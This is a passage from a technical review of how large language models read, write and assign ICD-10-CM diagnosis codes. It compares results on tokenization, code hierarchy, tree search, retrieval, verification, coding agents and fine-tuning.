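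Comparing models with different tokenizers gives a rough check on whether splitting codes in the wrong places causes the errors. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer groups up to three digits, while Llama's gives each digit its own token. Llama's tokenizer would give each character in S72.001A its own token, including the digit for the side of the body. If bad splits were the main problem, Llama 2 should have had an advantage in the Mount Sinai lookup test, but it came last on ICD-10-CM, far behind GPT-4. The models also differ in size and training data, so bad splits may still cause errors, but evidently not enough to outweigh those differences. GPT-4's score also rose between versions that presumably shared a tokenizer.

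Dwivedi and colleagues mention forecasting research in which putting spaces between the digits of a number gave each digit its own token and improved the predictions. Asking a model to write codes with spaces between the characters would be an easy test of the same idea. Replacing the code strings with new tokens, and using random tokens as a control, is a more thorough test.

### The upper levels of the tree

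The claim that ignorance of code structure causes the errors is weakest for the upper levels of the hierarchy. Five of the models in Lee and Lindsey's test named every diagnosis chapter, and GPT-4 probably gave the right category in about nine out of ten of its Mount Sinai answers.

Measurements inside the models are consistent with this. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) studied eleven open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They gave the models up to 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, sorted by the ICD chapter of the main diagnosis. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to look for features that respond to one chapter and not the others.

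They found such features in every model. The best single feature separated a chapter's notes from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The features responded more to the clinical story than to the name of the diagnosis. Of the ten best features for a chapter, two or three fired on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction". On average, fewer than one of the ten fired on notes from the neighbouring chapter.

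Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They asked each model to pick a note's chapter from a list of seventeen. While the model answered, they strengthened its internal signal for the right chapter. This raised the probability of the right answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen family and by less than 2 points in the Gemma family. For two of the six models, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

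These results concern diseases rather than codes, because the models read notes and chapter names but never codes such as I50.9. A model that understands medicine would distinguish heart disease from lung disease even if the ICD did not exist. The study also covers only chapters, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues doubted that the models' internal activity could distinguish single codes, though they did not test this.

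*H-Probes* (2026) describes a method that may show whether a language model represents the ICD hierarchy internally. It trains small linear models, called probes, to read the distance between two points in a tree, and the depth of each point, from a language model's internal activity. Researchers could fit a probe on codes from some ICD chapters and test it on others. If the probe places S72.001A nearer to S72.001B than to S72.002A, and nearer to both than to M62.830, the model represents at least part of the tree. Nobody appears to have done this with code strings in a general-purpose model.

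Studies of how health-record models represent ICD codes don't test whether ignorance of code structure causes language models' coding errors. *METHOD* (2025), for instance, maps how two models trained on patient histories represent their ICD tokens, to see whether related diseases have similar representations. Such models have tokens made for ICD codes, so they don't have to interpret code strings split by an ordinary tokenizer.

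### How GPT-4 read twenty codes

The most revealing published evidence on the lower levels, and on composition in particular, is one reply from GPT-4, mainly because of its mistakes. Lee and Lindsey gave their models twenty ICD-10-CM codes in random order, asked what they meant, and printed the answers in an appendix. Compared with the official titles, GPT-4 got one code completely right: M80.061D, an osteoporotic fracture of the right lower leg, seen at a later visit and healing normally.

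| Code | What GPT-4 got right | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| S92.021K | Displaced fracture in the foot; later visit; the bone has failed to knit | The bone (navicular instead of heel bone) and the side (left instead of right) |
| T58.93XA | Toxic effect; assault; initial encounter | The substance (chlorine instead of carbon monoxide) |
| C40.22 | Bone cancer; left lower limb | The type of bone (short instead of long) |
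| S82.402H | Fracture of the left fibula; later visit; delayed healing | The site (the ankle end instead of the shaft); it also called the fracture nondisplaced and left out that it was open |

Fifteen of the twenty codes end in a letter that indicates the type of encounter. GPT-4 interpreted eleven of these letters correctly and one, the H in S82.402H, partly correctly. The other three were all S, which marks a sequela, a lasting after-effect of an injury. GPT-4 interpreted them as marking a subsequent encounter, although it interpreted S correctly in two other codes.

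GPT-4 also gave the right intent for all three codes that have one (accidental for T36.5X1A, and assault for T44.3X3D and T58.93XA). The intent is the sixth character in the first two codes and the fifth in T58.93XA, so it had learned more than a fixed position for the intent.

GPT-4 correctly identified the side of the body more often when a code gives it in a separate digit. Six codes have a digit that gives only the side, and GPT-4 gave the correct side for five of them and left it out for the other. In six more codes, one character gives both the side and another fact. The 1 in S92.021K, for instance, means both "displaced" and "right". For these codes, GPT-4 gave the correct side once, gave the wrong side twice and left it out three times. With so few codes, a split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

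GPT-4 most often got the subject of the code wrong, such as the drug or the vehicle. It gave antimalarial drugs instead of aminoglycosides (a group of antibiotics) for T36.5X1A, and a pick-up truck instead of a three-wheeled vehicle for V32.9XXA. The general rules of ICD-10-CM don't determine that T58 is carbon monoxide or that T59.4 is chlorine, so a model has to learn such numbers entry by entry.

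So GPT-4 seems to have partly understood how codes are composed. It knew the parts that keep their meaning across thousands of codes, was shaky where some codes depart from the usual arrangement, and was weak on the numbers that no rule supplies. Better knowledge of the rules would have corrected some errors about left and right and the letter S, but it would have fully corrected few of the twenty answers. This is one reply to one prompt, from early 2024, so it can't show how often GPT-4 made each mistake.

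For T36.5X1A, Claude 3 named the right drug group but gave the wrong intent, the reverse of GPT-4's answer. GPT-3.5 described S36.241S, a cut to the pancreas, as a displaced fracture of the anterior process of the right heel bone, which is the correct description of S92.021, another code on the list. GPT-3.5 had evidently memorized the description but matched it to the wrong code.

Gemini's explanations for several answers relied on made-up rules, in which S stands for surgery and one of the digits gives the part of the body. For S82.402H, it read the 2 as the hand and described an operation on a broken hand bone. In ICD-10-CM, S codes are injuries. Gemini misread these codes even though it had named most of the diagnosis chapters correctly in the other test.

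### Rare codes and unlearned rules

Errors occur mostly in the characters after the category. This could be because models fail to compose codes correctly or because long codes tend to be rare, and both causes would produce a similar pattern of errors.

Fracture codes show how ignorance of code structure can be confused with unfamiliarity with a particular code. S82.40, an unspecified fracture of the shaft of the fibula, has 48 billable codes under it, because there are three values for the side and sixteen letters for the encounter. S82.402A, the first treatment of a closed fracture on the left, must be far more common than S82.402M, a later visit for an open fracture on the left that has failed to heal. A model that gets S82.402M wrong may not know how to combine the parts of a code, or it may never have seen that one.

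Comparisons within such a family could distinguish between the explanations. A model that assembles codes needs only the shared beginning and the letter, so it should write S82.402M about as reliably as S82.402A, while a model that memorises whole codes should do much worse on S82.402M. The published correlations between accuracy and frequency pool thousands of unrelated codes, so they can't show whether models assemble codes or memorise them.

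Some evidence favours memory as the cause of the errors. While developing their prompts, Soroush and colleagues found descriptions for which no wording got the models to give the right code. A better prompt can help a model apply a rule it knows, but can't supply a code it never stored. Lunardi and colleagues tested lookup in both directions and found that Llama 3.1 70B could recite a code's description and then fail to give the code for that description, which also suggests a memory problem.

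More examples of rare codes also help, at least for trained classifiers. Falis and colleagues added notes written by GPT-3.5 to their MIMIC-IV training data for 114 codes that had few or no examples. Macro-F1 on those codes rose from 6.6% to 11.9% for CAML and from 13.9% to 17.7% for MultiResCNN, but only from 14.5% to 15.0% for LAAT. The added notes didn't change how the classifiers represented code structure, and all three scores remained low. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) trained two small Qwen language models on coded notes and reports that finding rare codes remained difficult afterwards.

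Memorising whole codes doesn't explain every error, however. A model that stored only whole codes shouldn't produce one that doesn't exist, yet GPT-4 did so in the Mount Sinai test, and a model in the review by Yuan and colleagues added a seventh character to N17.9. The models apparently also store fragments and patterns, and fill gaps in what they have memorised with plausible characters.

### Reading codes and writing them

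If language models could not interpret code strings, they should also do badly when given codes as input. Al Nahian, Delcher and colleagues (2025) provide an incidental test of this in *Large Language Models for Drug Overdose Prediction from Longitudinal Medical Records*. They gave GPT-4o and the medical model MedGemma 27B the insurance records of American patients, with up to 30 earlier visits each, and asked whether the patient would overdose in the next 7 or 30 days. One version of the prompt described each diagnosis and procedure in words, while another gave only the codes, for example N18.9 instead of "chronic kidney disease, unspecified".

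These are GPT-4o's F1 scores in percent, on 900 test patients for each time window:

| | Descriptions | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, prompt only | 54.3 | 52.7 |
| 30 days, prompt only | 57.2 | 54.3 |
| 7 days, after fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| 30 days, after fine-tuning | 72.6 | 71.7 |

Without fine-tuning, descriptions had a small advantage over codes. After fine-tuning on 900 patients, the difference was under one point and favored descriptions in one window and codes in the other. MedGemma scored 2 to 3 points lower with codes than with descriptions. Using codes shortened the average prompt by about a quarter, from 5,510 tokens to 4,147.

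The scores without fine-tuning are less impressive than they look. A third of the test patients had overdosed, so a model that predicted an overdose for everybody would have an F1 of

2·300 / (2·300 + 600 + 0) = 0.50.

GPT-4o's Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) was 0.38 with descriptions and 0.35 with codes for the 7-day window, and 0.41 and 0.35 for the 30-day window. It therefore got information out of the codes, but the task doesn't require much information from them. The prescriptions apparently remained in words in both versions and may provide much of the predictive information.

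Reading a code is easier than writing one because a model doesn't need the whole code to see that a patient is at risk. The category F11 is enough to show that F11.20 has something to do with opioids. If the model misreads the last digit, it loses almost no useful information, and the other codes in the record help it to guess. To write F11.20 on a claim, it needs every character, and the surrounding text can't make up for a wrong one. The overdose results are therefore consistent with the lookup tests, since models can identify roughly what a code is about but often can't reproduce it exactly.

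GPT-4's reply to Lee and Lindsey shows that reading codes exactly is also hard, at least for rare codes given without context. Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that both models can use codes effectively. This holds for predicting overdoses, but perhaps not for tasks that depend on the exact side or stage of a disease.

### An experiment that could decide

The code list is public, and at least part of it is probably in the training text of every large model. So when a model writes a code correctly, nobody can tell whether it recalled the code or assembled it from its parts. Researchers could remove this doubt by fine-tuning an open-weight model on pairs of codes and descriptions and leaving chosen codes out of the training set.

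Some of the withheld codes should be predictable from the rest of the list, and others should not. A model that is given S82.401A, S82.401M and S82.402A with their descriptions has enough information to write S82.402M, but nobody could work out that calf spasm is M62.831 by studying other muscle codes. A model that memorises codes would fail on both kinds, while one that assembles them would succeed only on the predictable ones. A model that succeeded on both must have encountered the withheld codes in its original training.

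Each October's update of ICD-10-CM provides a natural version of this test, because a model trained before the update can't have seen the new codes. Only codes whose numbers follow from a rule would be suitable. When M54.5 was split into M54.50, M54.51 and M54.59, for example, a model could not have worked out from any rule which number each kind of low back pain would get.

ICD-10-PCS would suit the purpose better, since it builds every procedure code by rule from seven characters. *A Method for Modeling Co-Occurrence Propensity of Clinical Codes* (2015) used this structure to link each procedure code to a set of clinical concepts, such as the body system and the type of operation, so that a program could treat a code as a combination of parts. *Explainable ICD Coding via Entity Linking* (2025) prompts BioMistral, a medical language model, for the diagnosis or procedure code that matches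 a marked phrase in a clinical report.

A test of composition would have to score every character separately. In the early Mount Sinai test, GPT-4 got none of 100 procedure codes completely right, but this result is compatible with a model that gets more than half of the characters right. If a model got each of a code's seven characters right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, it would get a whole code right about 2.8% of the time (0.6⁷) and would still fail on all 100 codes about 6% of the time.

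ICD-11 would allow another test because it lets coders combine codes. For example, a coder can attach the same code for "right" to the code for a fracture or for many other conditions. Language models have learned little about ICD-11, so the prompt would have to supply the individual codes, and the test would measure only whether a model can combine them correctly. A model could do this without having learned the rules of ICD-10-CM during training, and vice versa.

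No experiment of these kinds on a general-purpose language model appears to have been published. Outsiders couldn't run the version with withheld codes on the most advanced commercial models, because they don't control what those models are trained on. They could still run the tests on newly added codes, procedure codes and ICD-11 combinations.

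## Giving the model the code hierarchy when it answers

If a model hasn't learned the code list well enough, a program can show it the list while it works. If poor recall of codes is the main cause of the errors, the model should do well once it is shown the right code.

Puts (2025), in *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant*, estimates that the descriptions of the diagnosis codes alone come to about 2.5 million tokens, far more than GPT-4 could read at once, so every design needs a way to choose which codes to show the model. Tree search starts at the chapters and works down the hierarchy, expand and verify adds the neighbours of a code the model has already proposed, and retrieval looks for descriptions that resemble the wording of the note.

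### Tree search

Boyle and colleagues turned to tree search after they saw GPT-4 pair codes with the wrong descriptions. It gave C63.2 as cancer of the left testis, for example, when C63.2 is cancer of the scrotum. In Boyle and colleagues' design, the model never writes a code:

1. The program shows the model the note and the titles of all the ICD-10-CM chapters, and asks whether the note mentions anything related to each title.
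2. The model answers yes or no for each title and gives its evidence for a yes.
3. The program matches the titles with a yes to their codes. It adds any billable codes to the answer and puts the others in a queue.
4. It takes the next code from the queue, shows the model the titles of that code's children and asks the same question.
5. It stops when the queue is empty or after 50 prompts.

The model needs no memory of the code list, so it can assign a code that is newer than its training text. Boyle and colleagues tested the design on 250 Spanish case notes from a public collection, CodiEsp, after translating them into English. These are the scores in percent:

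| System | Recall | Precision | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 24.2 | 16.1 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4, tree search | 33.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 16.3 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-3.5, tree search | 20.6 | 15.9 | 17.9 | 20.8 |
| PLM-ICD | 21.3 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 21.6 |

(The paper's abstract gives a micro-F1 of 15.7 for GPT-4 with tree search, but the precision and recall in its table work out to 13.8.)

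Tree search raised macro-F1 for both models, which suggests it helped with rare codes. But GPT-4 proposed nearly four codes for every one the human coders had assigned, compared with one and a half under the plain prompt. The model evaluates each description separately, so it can accept several codes that exclude each other. For one patient it returned both B27.80 (mononucleosis without complications) and B27.89 (mononucleosis with complications).

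GPT-4 kept the right chapter for 83.5% of the correct codes, but the right block for only 50.1% and the right category for 40.1%. The limit of 50 prompts can't explain the loss at the block level, because that level takes at most one prompt per chapter. Once the model rejects a parent, it can't reach any code below it, even one whose description it would have recognised. Small losses also compound, so a model that kept the right branch 90% of the time at each of five levels would reach only 59% of the right codes (0.9⁵).

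*Code Like Humans* gives a reason why working down the code hierarchy is hard. Sepsis appears 39 times in the classification, in several chapters. For example, A22.7 is sepsis from anthrax, and T81.44 is sepsis after a procedure. A model working down the hierarchy from a note that mentions sepsis has to choose a chapter before it sees any of these entries, whereas human coders start from the alphabetical index, which lists them together.

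### A model trained for the descent

Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to descend the code hierarchy in a similar way when coding discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. At each turn, the model receives the children of everything it selected in the previous turn and picks from them. The program rejects any choice that isn't on the list, so the model can't assign an invalid code. A full descent takes about 12 to 14 turns.

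The trained model reached a micro-F1 of 0.709 on 1,000 test summaries with a tree of the 50 most common codes, and 0.527 with a tree of 15,761 codes. Macro-F1 fell much further, from 0.651 to 0.256, so most of the difficulty lies in the rare codes. The model kept the right chapter about 80% of the time with either tree, but with the larger tree its recall fell at each further level, to 0.49 for the full code.

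These scores depended on training as well as the tree. The same model without training scored about 0.001 because it failed to follow the procedure. The larger tree left out every code that no patient in the data had received, about four fifths of the official list, so the model never had to reject those codes.

Singh and colleagues report that their model beat three classifiers trained on the same data. The best of these, LAAT, had a micro-F1 of 0.483 on the larger code set. But the classifiers had far less training data than usual, and Boyle and colleagues cite a classifier with a micro-F1 of 0.585 on MIMIC-IV. A fairer comparison uses the version of the descent trained on 2,000 notes. It nearly matched LAAT on micro-F1, at 0.478, and had more than twice its macro-F1 (0.217 against 0.099). Choosing codes level by level therefore seems to help with rare codes when training examples are scarce.

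### Expand and verify

Yuan and colleagues designed their method for near misses. The model first codes the note in the usual way. For each code ĉ that it proposes, a program then collects related codes:

Expand(ĉ) = S(ĉ) ∪ C(ĉ) ∪ N₁(ĉ) ∪ N₂(ĉ)

The sign ∪ combines the sets. S(ĉ) contains the siblings of the proposed code ĉ, and C(ĉ) contains its cousins. N₁(ĉ) and N₂(ĉ) contain the codes one and two cross-references away in the alphabetical index. The proposed code must also stay among the choices, or a correct first answer would be lost. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the combined set contains 0.05% to 0.5% of the code list, or roughly 36 to 360 codes.

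If the model proposes S72.001A for a broken right hip, the code tree supplies 47 related codes. The 15 siblings differ only in the final letter, which describes the encounter, and the 32 cousins cover the left hip and the unspecified side. This makes a wrong side or letter easy to correct. But S72.141A, the fracture slightly lower in the same bone, is not a cousin, so it could enter the list only through the index.

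In the second step, a model reads the note and picks the best match from the list, as in a multiple-choice question. Yuan and colleagues tested this step separately by expanding the correct code, so that the right answer was always on offer. These are the accuracies of Sonnet-3.5v2 in percent:

| Choices offered | Descriptions only | Codes only | Codes and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 88.3 | 82.5 | 82.1 |
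| Cousins | 90.3 | 86.6 | 87.4 |
| Index, one step | 85.8 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| Index, two steps | 87.4 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| All combined | 82.2 | 78.9 | 77.3 |

Sonnet did best when it couldn't see the codes. However, the codes-only column is some evidence against the idea that models can't interpret code strings. From bare codes that mostly differ in their last character, Sonnet picked the right sibling 82.5% of the time. It may sometimes have succeeded by choosing the most familiar code, which is often the right one, but a model that treated the strings as arbitrary would probably do much worse.

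Weaker models did poorly on the same task. Given codes and descriptions, Haiku-3 picked the right sibling 52.2% of the time, and LLaMA-3.1-8B picked the right code from the combined list only 23.1% of the time. Yuan and colleagues used Sonnet-3.5v2 as the verifier in all their end-to-end tests, whichever model proposed the codes.

### What verification adds

These are the exact-match F1 scores on the outpatient notes, in percent. The last column shows what the score would be if the verifier always picked the right code when it was on the list.

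| Model that proposed the codes | Before | After verification | With perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |
| Haiku-3 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Sonnet-3.5v1, best prompt | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| Haiku-3, fine-tuned | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |

Verification added 5.6 points to Haiku-3, 0.7 points to the fine-tuned Haiku-3 and nothing to Sonnet-3.5v1. Yuan and colleagues describe the fine-tuned Haiku-3's score of 57.6 with verification as a gain of 16 points over the baseline, but fine-tuning accounts for 15.3 of those points. Some of the 5.6-point gain for plain Haiku-3 may come from a stronger model reading the note again rather than from the code tree.

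The verifier's accuracy explains most of the pattern. If it picks the right code 82.2% of the time when that code is on the list, as in the separate test, the final score should be about 0.822 times the score with perfect selection, or 44.5 for Haiku-3, 55.3 for the fine-tuned version and 54.6 for Sonnet-3.5v1. The real scores are one to three points higher but follow the same pattern. A verifier that is wrong nearly a fifth of the time also turns some correct answers into wrong ones, and it has more correct answers to change when the first answers are better. Yuan and colleagues also write that stronger models need a more accurate verifier to benefit.

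A shorter list containing only siblings worked about as well. Haiku-3 reached 48.0 and Sonnet-3.5v1 reached 56.5, slightly above their scores with all four sets. Cousins and index neighbours make the list more likely to include the right code, but they also add plausible wrong codes.

Perfect selection would recover 21% to 24% of the points that the three language-model versions were missing, close to the fifth that near misses account for under partial-credit scoring of the same notes. (A real verifier can still score higher than a perfect one. With siblings alone, PLM-ICD scored 28.1 with the real verifier and 25.8 with the perfect one, perhaps because the real one also removed some surplus codes.) A verifier that only looks near the codes the model has already proposed cannot recover the remaining points, which make up at least three quarters of the shortfall.

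### Retrieval

In retrieval, a program turns every code description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with a phrase from the note, finds the closest descriptions and gives them to the model to choose from. This method doesn't depend on the tree or on a first answer.

Puts tried this on the Spanish CodiEsp notes, with GPT-4 choosing from 50 retrieved descriptions for each condition. The system reached an F1 of 0.457 on diagnoses, compared with 0.687 for the best earlier system. The main problem was the search. In a sample of 380 diagnosis codes, the 50 results did not include the right code 42.1% of the time when the program searched with the words of the note, and 37.1% of the time when GPT-4 first rewrote those words in the style of an official description.

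Clinical notes and official code titles often have no words in common. Puts gives the example of "lower limb weakness", which a coder may have to file under a title like "Other malaise". He concludes that a system should use the alphabetical index, as human coders do.

*Large language models as medical code selectors* (Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) is a primary care benchmark that shows how much a better search list can help. It used the International Classification of Primary Care, which is separate from ICD and has about 1,300 categories. The search engine covered 73,563 expressions linked to those codes, including synonyms, abbreviations and everyday terms. The researchers gave 33 models 437 short Portuguese expressions that users had typed into a coding website, along with the search results, and asked for one code or none for each.

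| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search results | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o with search results | 0.70–0.74 |
| First search result, no language model | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.5 with search results, the best model | 0.87 |

When given search results, 28 of the 33 models beat the rule of always choosing the first result, by at most 0.07. GPT-4o did not beat it. Most of the success came from the search engine, and the models added a modest improvement.

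Most of the models almost stopped fabricating codes. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues suspect the search results were responsible, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that a classification with so few categories is easier to remember. The models rarely returned an empty answer when nothing on the list fitted. Of the answers counted as wrong, 35% were for expressions too vague to have a code.

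The search list can also consist of past cases. Klang and colleagues tested nine models on 500 emergency visits at Mount Sinai, the hospital system that also ran the 2024 lookup test. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* explains that the model first wrote the diagnosis in plain language and then chose a code from a list of similar entries. AJMC (2025), a trade publication, reports that models with this lookup step, including smaller open ones, outperformed both the physicians and the same kind of models without it.

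According to Anjos de Almeida and colleagues, the ten entries on each list came from more than a million earlier emergency visits. Such a list contains codes that doctors use, so it probably helps with common conditions, but it may also pass on local coding habits.

### Agents that use the coding manuals

Several newer systems combine search, the tree and the official guidelines. *Code Like Humans* divides the work into four fixed steps, modelled on the procedure for coders in Britain's National Health Service. The table shows how the steps performed with the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on MDACE, the MIMIC records with marked evidence:

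| Step | What the model does | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies out phrases that may justify a code | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Chooses matching terms in the alphabetical index | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Checks the candidates against the tree and the chapter's guidelines | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 4 | Removes codes that conflict and settles the order | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Between steps 1 and 2, a program searches the index for the terms closest to each phrase. Steps 2 to 4 remove many wrong codes but also some right ones. The final micro-F1 was 0.43 and the macro-F1 was 0.28, compared with 0.48 and 0.25 for PLM-ICD.

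Those figures come from a version restricted to about 1,000 codes, all of which occur in MDACE. With the same restriction, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.28 when the prompt only listed the codes and 0.38 when it worked through the four steps. When the researchers opened the system to all 70,000 codes, the score fell to 0.32 and macro-F1 fell from 0.24 to 0.14.

The paper also tested what information helps with step 3. The researchers mixed the right codes with similar wrong ones, and the model did worse as the number of wrong codes grew. Adding short descriptions to the bare codes improved the scores, and adding the chapter's guidelines improved them further.

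*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* compares this fixed procedure with an agent, a model that decides for itself which tool to use next. The agent had nine tools for searching the index and other tables, browsing the children of a code, reading the tabular list and guidelines, and submitting codes. The researchers ran both on MIMIC-IV summaries and sorted the codes by how often they occur in the training data, with "rare" meaning at most 100 times and "common" more than 1,000. These are the micro-F1 scores, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model in the first three columns:

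| Codes | No tools | Agent with tools | Fixed steps | PLM-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chapters, rare | 0.182 | 0.354 | 0.560 | 0.227 |
| All chapters, uncommon | 0.285 | 0.425 | 0.483 | 0.471 |
| All chapters, common | 0.498 | 0.577 | 0.607 | 0.656 |
| Injuries and their causes, rare | 0.142 | 0.276 | 0.010 | 0.256 |
| Injuries and their causes, uncommon | 0.249 | 0.363 | 0.027 | 0.375 |
| Injuries and their causes, common | 0.050 | 0.280 | 0.013 | 0.435 |

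Tools roughly doubled the scores of all three models compared, Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 Plus and GLM-5 Turbo, on rare codes. On common codes the gain was small, and Qwen did slightly worse with tools. This fits the explanation that models remember rare codes poorly. On rare codes, the tools helped Opus mainly by keeping it from proposing wrong codes. Its precision rose from 0.127 to 0.317, while its recall rose only from 0.322 to 0.399.

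The experiment removed all nine tools at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the code tree and how much from the index or the guidelines.

The fixed procedure did best overall of the three Opus set-ups but failed almost completely on injuries and their causes. An injury usually needs several codes together, such as one for the fracture, one for the fall and one for the place. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* attributes the failure to the fixed search, which can't go back for the companion codes. The search may be weak for these chapters anyway, since *Code Like Humans* had already found that its program often missed the right index terms for injuries and external causes, even when it searched with phrases that experts had marked.

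Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Travel on the ICD Tree*, let an agent go back up the tree if it takes a wrong branch early. At each node, their program also shows the agent the coding rules for that part of the classification. In one case, the agent starts in the chapter on digestive diseases and finds a code for a polyp of the duodenum. The pathology report describes the polyp as an adenoma, and the rules place adenomas among the tumours, so the agent backtracks and finds D13.2, the code for a benign tumour of the duodenum.

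The test used 560 Chinese hospital records and asked only for the main diagnosis. Xu and colleagues favoured records in which the text did not state that diagnosis outright. The table shows the share of correct codes, in percent, for some of the seven models:

| Model | Retrieval, then choice from 40 codes | Agent on the tree | Agent on the tree, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.0 | 39.5 | 43.8 |
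| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 34.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.9 | 26.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.8 | 19.5 | 29.8 |

In the last column, the agent can also see which branches lead to codes that resemble its query. With this search, it beat retrieval for five of the seven models. DeepSeek's advantage is 21 records in a single run, which could be due to chance, but the gains in the other models make chance a less likely explanation overall. Without search, no model did better on the tree than with retrieval, and the smaller Qwen3 models did much worse.

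The agent with search used about 408,000 tokens per record, compared with 32,000 for retrieval. Xu and colleagues argue that billing errors cost more than the extra computing.

### Errors that disappear and errors that remain

Invalid codes are the easiest errors to remove. In Singh and colleagues' system, the program accepts only codes it has just shown the model, and the nine-tool agent can submit only codes it has found in a search. A simple check against the official list would catch the same invalid codes. These designs also give the model a chance to choose a real code instead, though it may still choose the wrong one.

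The designs also remove some near misses. The verifier in Yuan and colleagues' pipeline corrected M25.561 to M25.562 for the patient with left knee pain. It also changed R78.71, an abnormal lead level, to R78.9, an unspecified substance in the blood, but the right code was R79.9. Wrong final characters accounted for only 0–3% of the nine-tool agent's missed codes for injuries and their causes. Once the agent had found the right base code, the tabular list was enough for it to get the ending right.

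Near misses were harder to eliminate in the Chinese records. In 44% of the errors that DeepSeek's search agent made, the disease was roughly right, but the code included details that the record didn't support, was too general, or got a detail wrong, such as the side of the body. Another 49% named the wrong disease or organ.

Missed conditions remain the largest problem on full hospital records. In *Code Like Humans*, the final answers missed 54 of every 100 correct codes, and 38 of those 54 were already missing after the first step, before the model had looked at any candidate codes. The phrases it overlooked include abbreviations such as "Hx of CVA" (a past stroke), remarks about smoking, and drug names such as warfarin.

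For the nine-tool agent, 66% to 86% of the missed injury and external-cause codes never appeared in any of its searches. Many were Y92 codes, which record where an injury happened, because nothing in the note prompts a search for them. Some codes have no evidence in the note. Singh and colleagues describe a patient whose hospital codes included high cholesterol, which the discharge summary never mentions. Their model didn't open the chapter on metabolic diseases, and nothing in the summary pointed to it.

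Backtracking can correct some early wrong choices of branch, but an agent goes back up the tree only if it has some sign that it has gone wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute only about 10% of the search agent's failures to navigation, but 45% to a wrong initial judgement and 36% to misreading the record. Retrieval has a similar weakness, even though it has no branches. In 56% of its failures, the right code was not among the 40 codes retrieved.

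Models also still submit surplus codes, because looking up a code confirms what it means but not whether it should be reported. The agents with nine tools had looked up between 74% and 95% of their wrong codes in the tabular list before submitting them. In one case, the discharge diagnosis was "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis". Opus 4.6 looked up the rule on uncertain diagnoses in hospital patients and coded both conditions correctly. It then added sleep apnoea from the patient's medical history, which the hospital had not coded.

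## Training the model on codes and coded notes

Researchers can teach a model the code list by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, instead of showing it the list every time it answers. Some groups train the model on entries from the list, so that it learns which code goes with which description. Others train it on coded notes, so that it also learns what coders choose to report.

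### Memorising the list

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, hypothesised that language models code badly because they lack specialised knowledge. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 74,260 ICD-10-CM codes and their official descriptions. They then gave the models the descriptions and asked for the codes. GPT-4o mini's exact-match rate rose from 3.35% to 97.48%, and the Llama models' rates rose from under 1% to almost 99%.

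Hou and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same complete list of codes, so the models could score high by memorization alone. A model with enough capacity could do as well on a list with the codes shuffled among the descriptions, even though that list would have no hierarchy or composition to learn. To find out whether the models had learned the structure of the codes, the researchers would have had to withhold some codes from training.

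The second round of training, which taught the models to cope with changes in wording, did use different codes for training and testing. But every code in that round had already appeared in the first round, so the later tests measure whether a model recognises a familiar code under an unfamiliar description.

The 97% counts against the explanation that models make coding errors because ordinary tokens prevent them from storing the right strings. The models apparently kept their ordinary tokenizers, and even the smallest one learned to write nearly the whole list. Awkward tokens may still make codes harder to learn, and tokens designed for codes may help in other ways.

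### Other wordings of the same diagnosis

Hou and colleagues' tests with altered descriptions show how closely the models had tied each code to its official title. These are exact-match rates in percent, after training on the list alone and after the second round:

| Description | Llama 1B, list only | Llama 1B, second round | GPT-4o mini, list only | GPT-4o mini, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
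| Abbreviated | 93.8 | 96.6 | 93.1 | 95.6 |
| With typing errors | 58.4 | 94.2 | 83.8 | 94.0 |
| Inside a sentence | 49.5 | 97.3 | 64.6 | 93.9 |
| With the words reordered | 36.2 | 87.5 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| Two to five joined together | 3.9 | 98.0 | 10.9 | 94.1 |

The smallest Llama model gave the right code for almost every official title, but for only about a third of the titles whose words the researchers had reordered, such as "Intrathoracic lymph nodes Burkitt lymphoma" in place of "Burkitt lymphoma, intrathoracic lymph nodes". The 8-billion-parameter model gave the right code for 78.2% of the reordered titles.

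The failure on joined descriptions probably has another cause, because the two descriptions in Hou and colleagues' example match the official ones word for word. Each answer in the first round of training contained only one code, so the models may have learned to stop after one.

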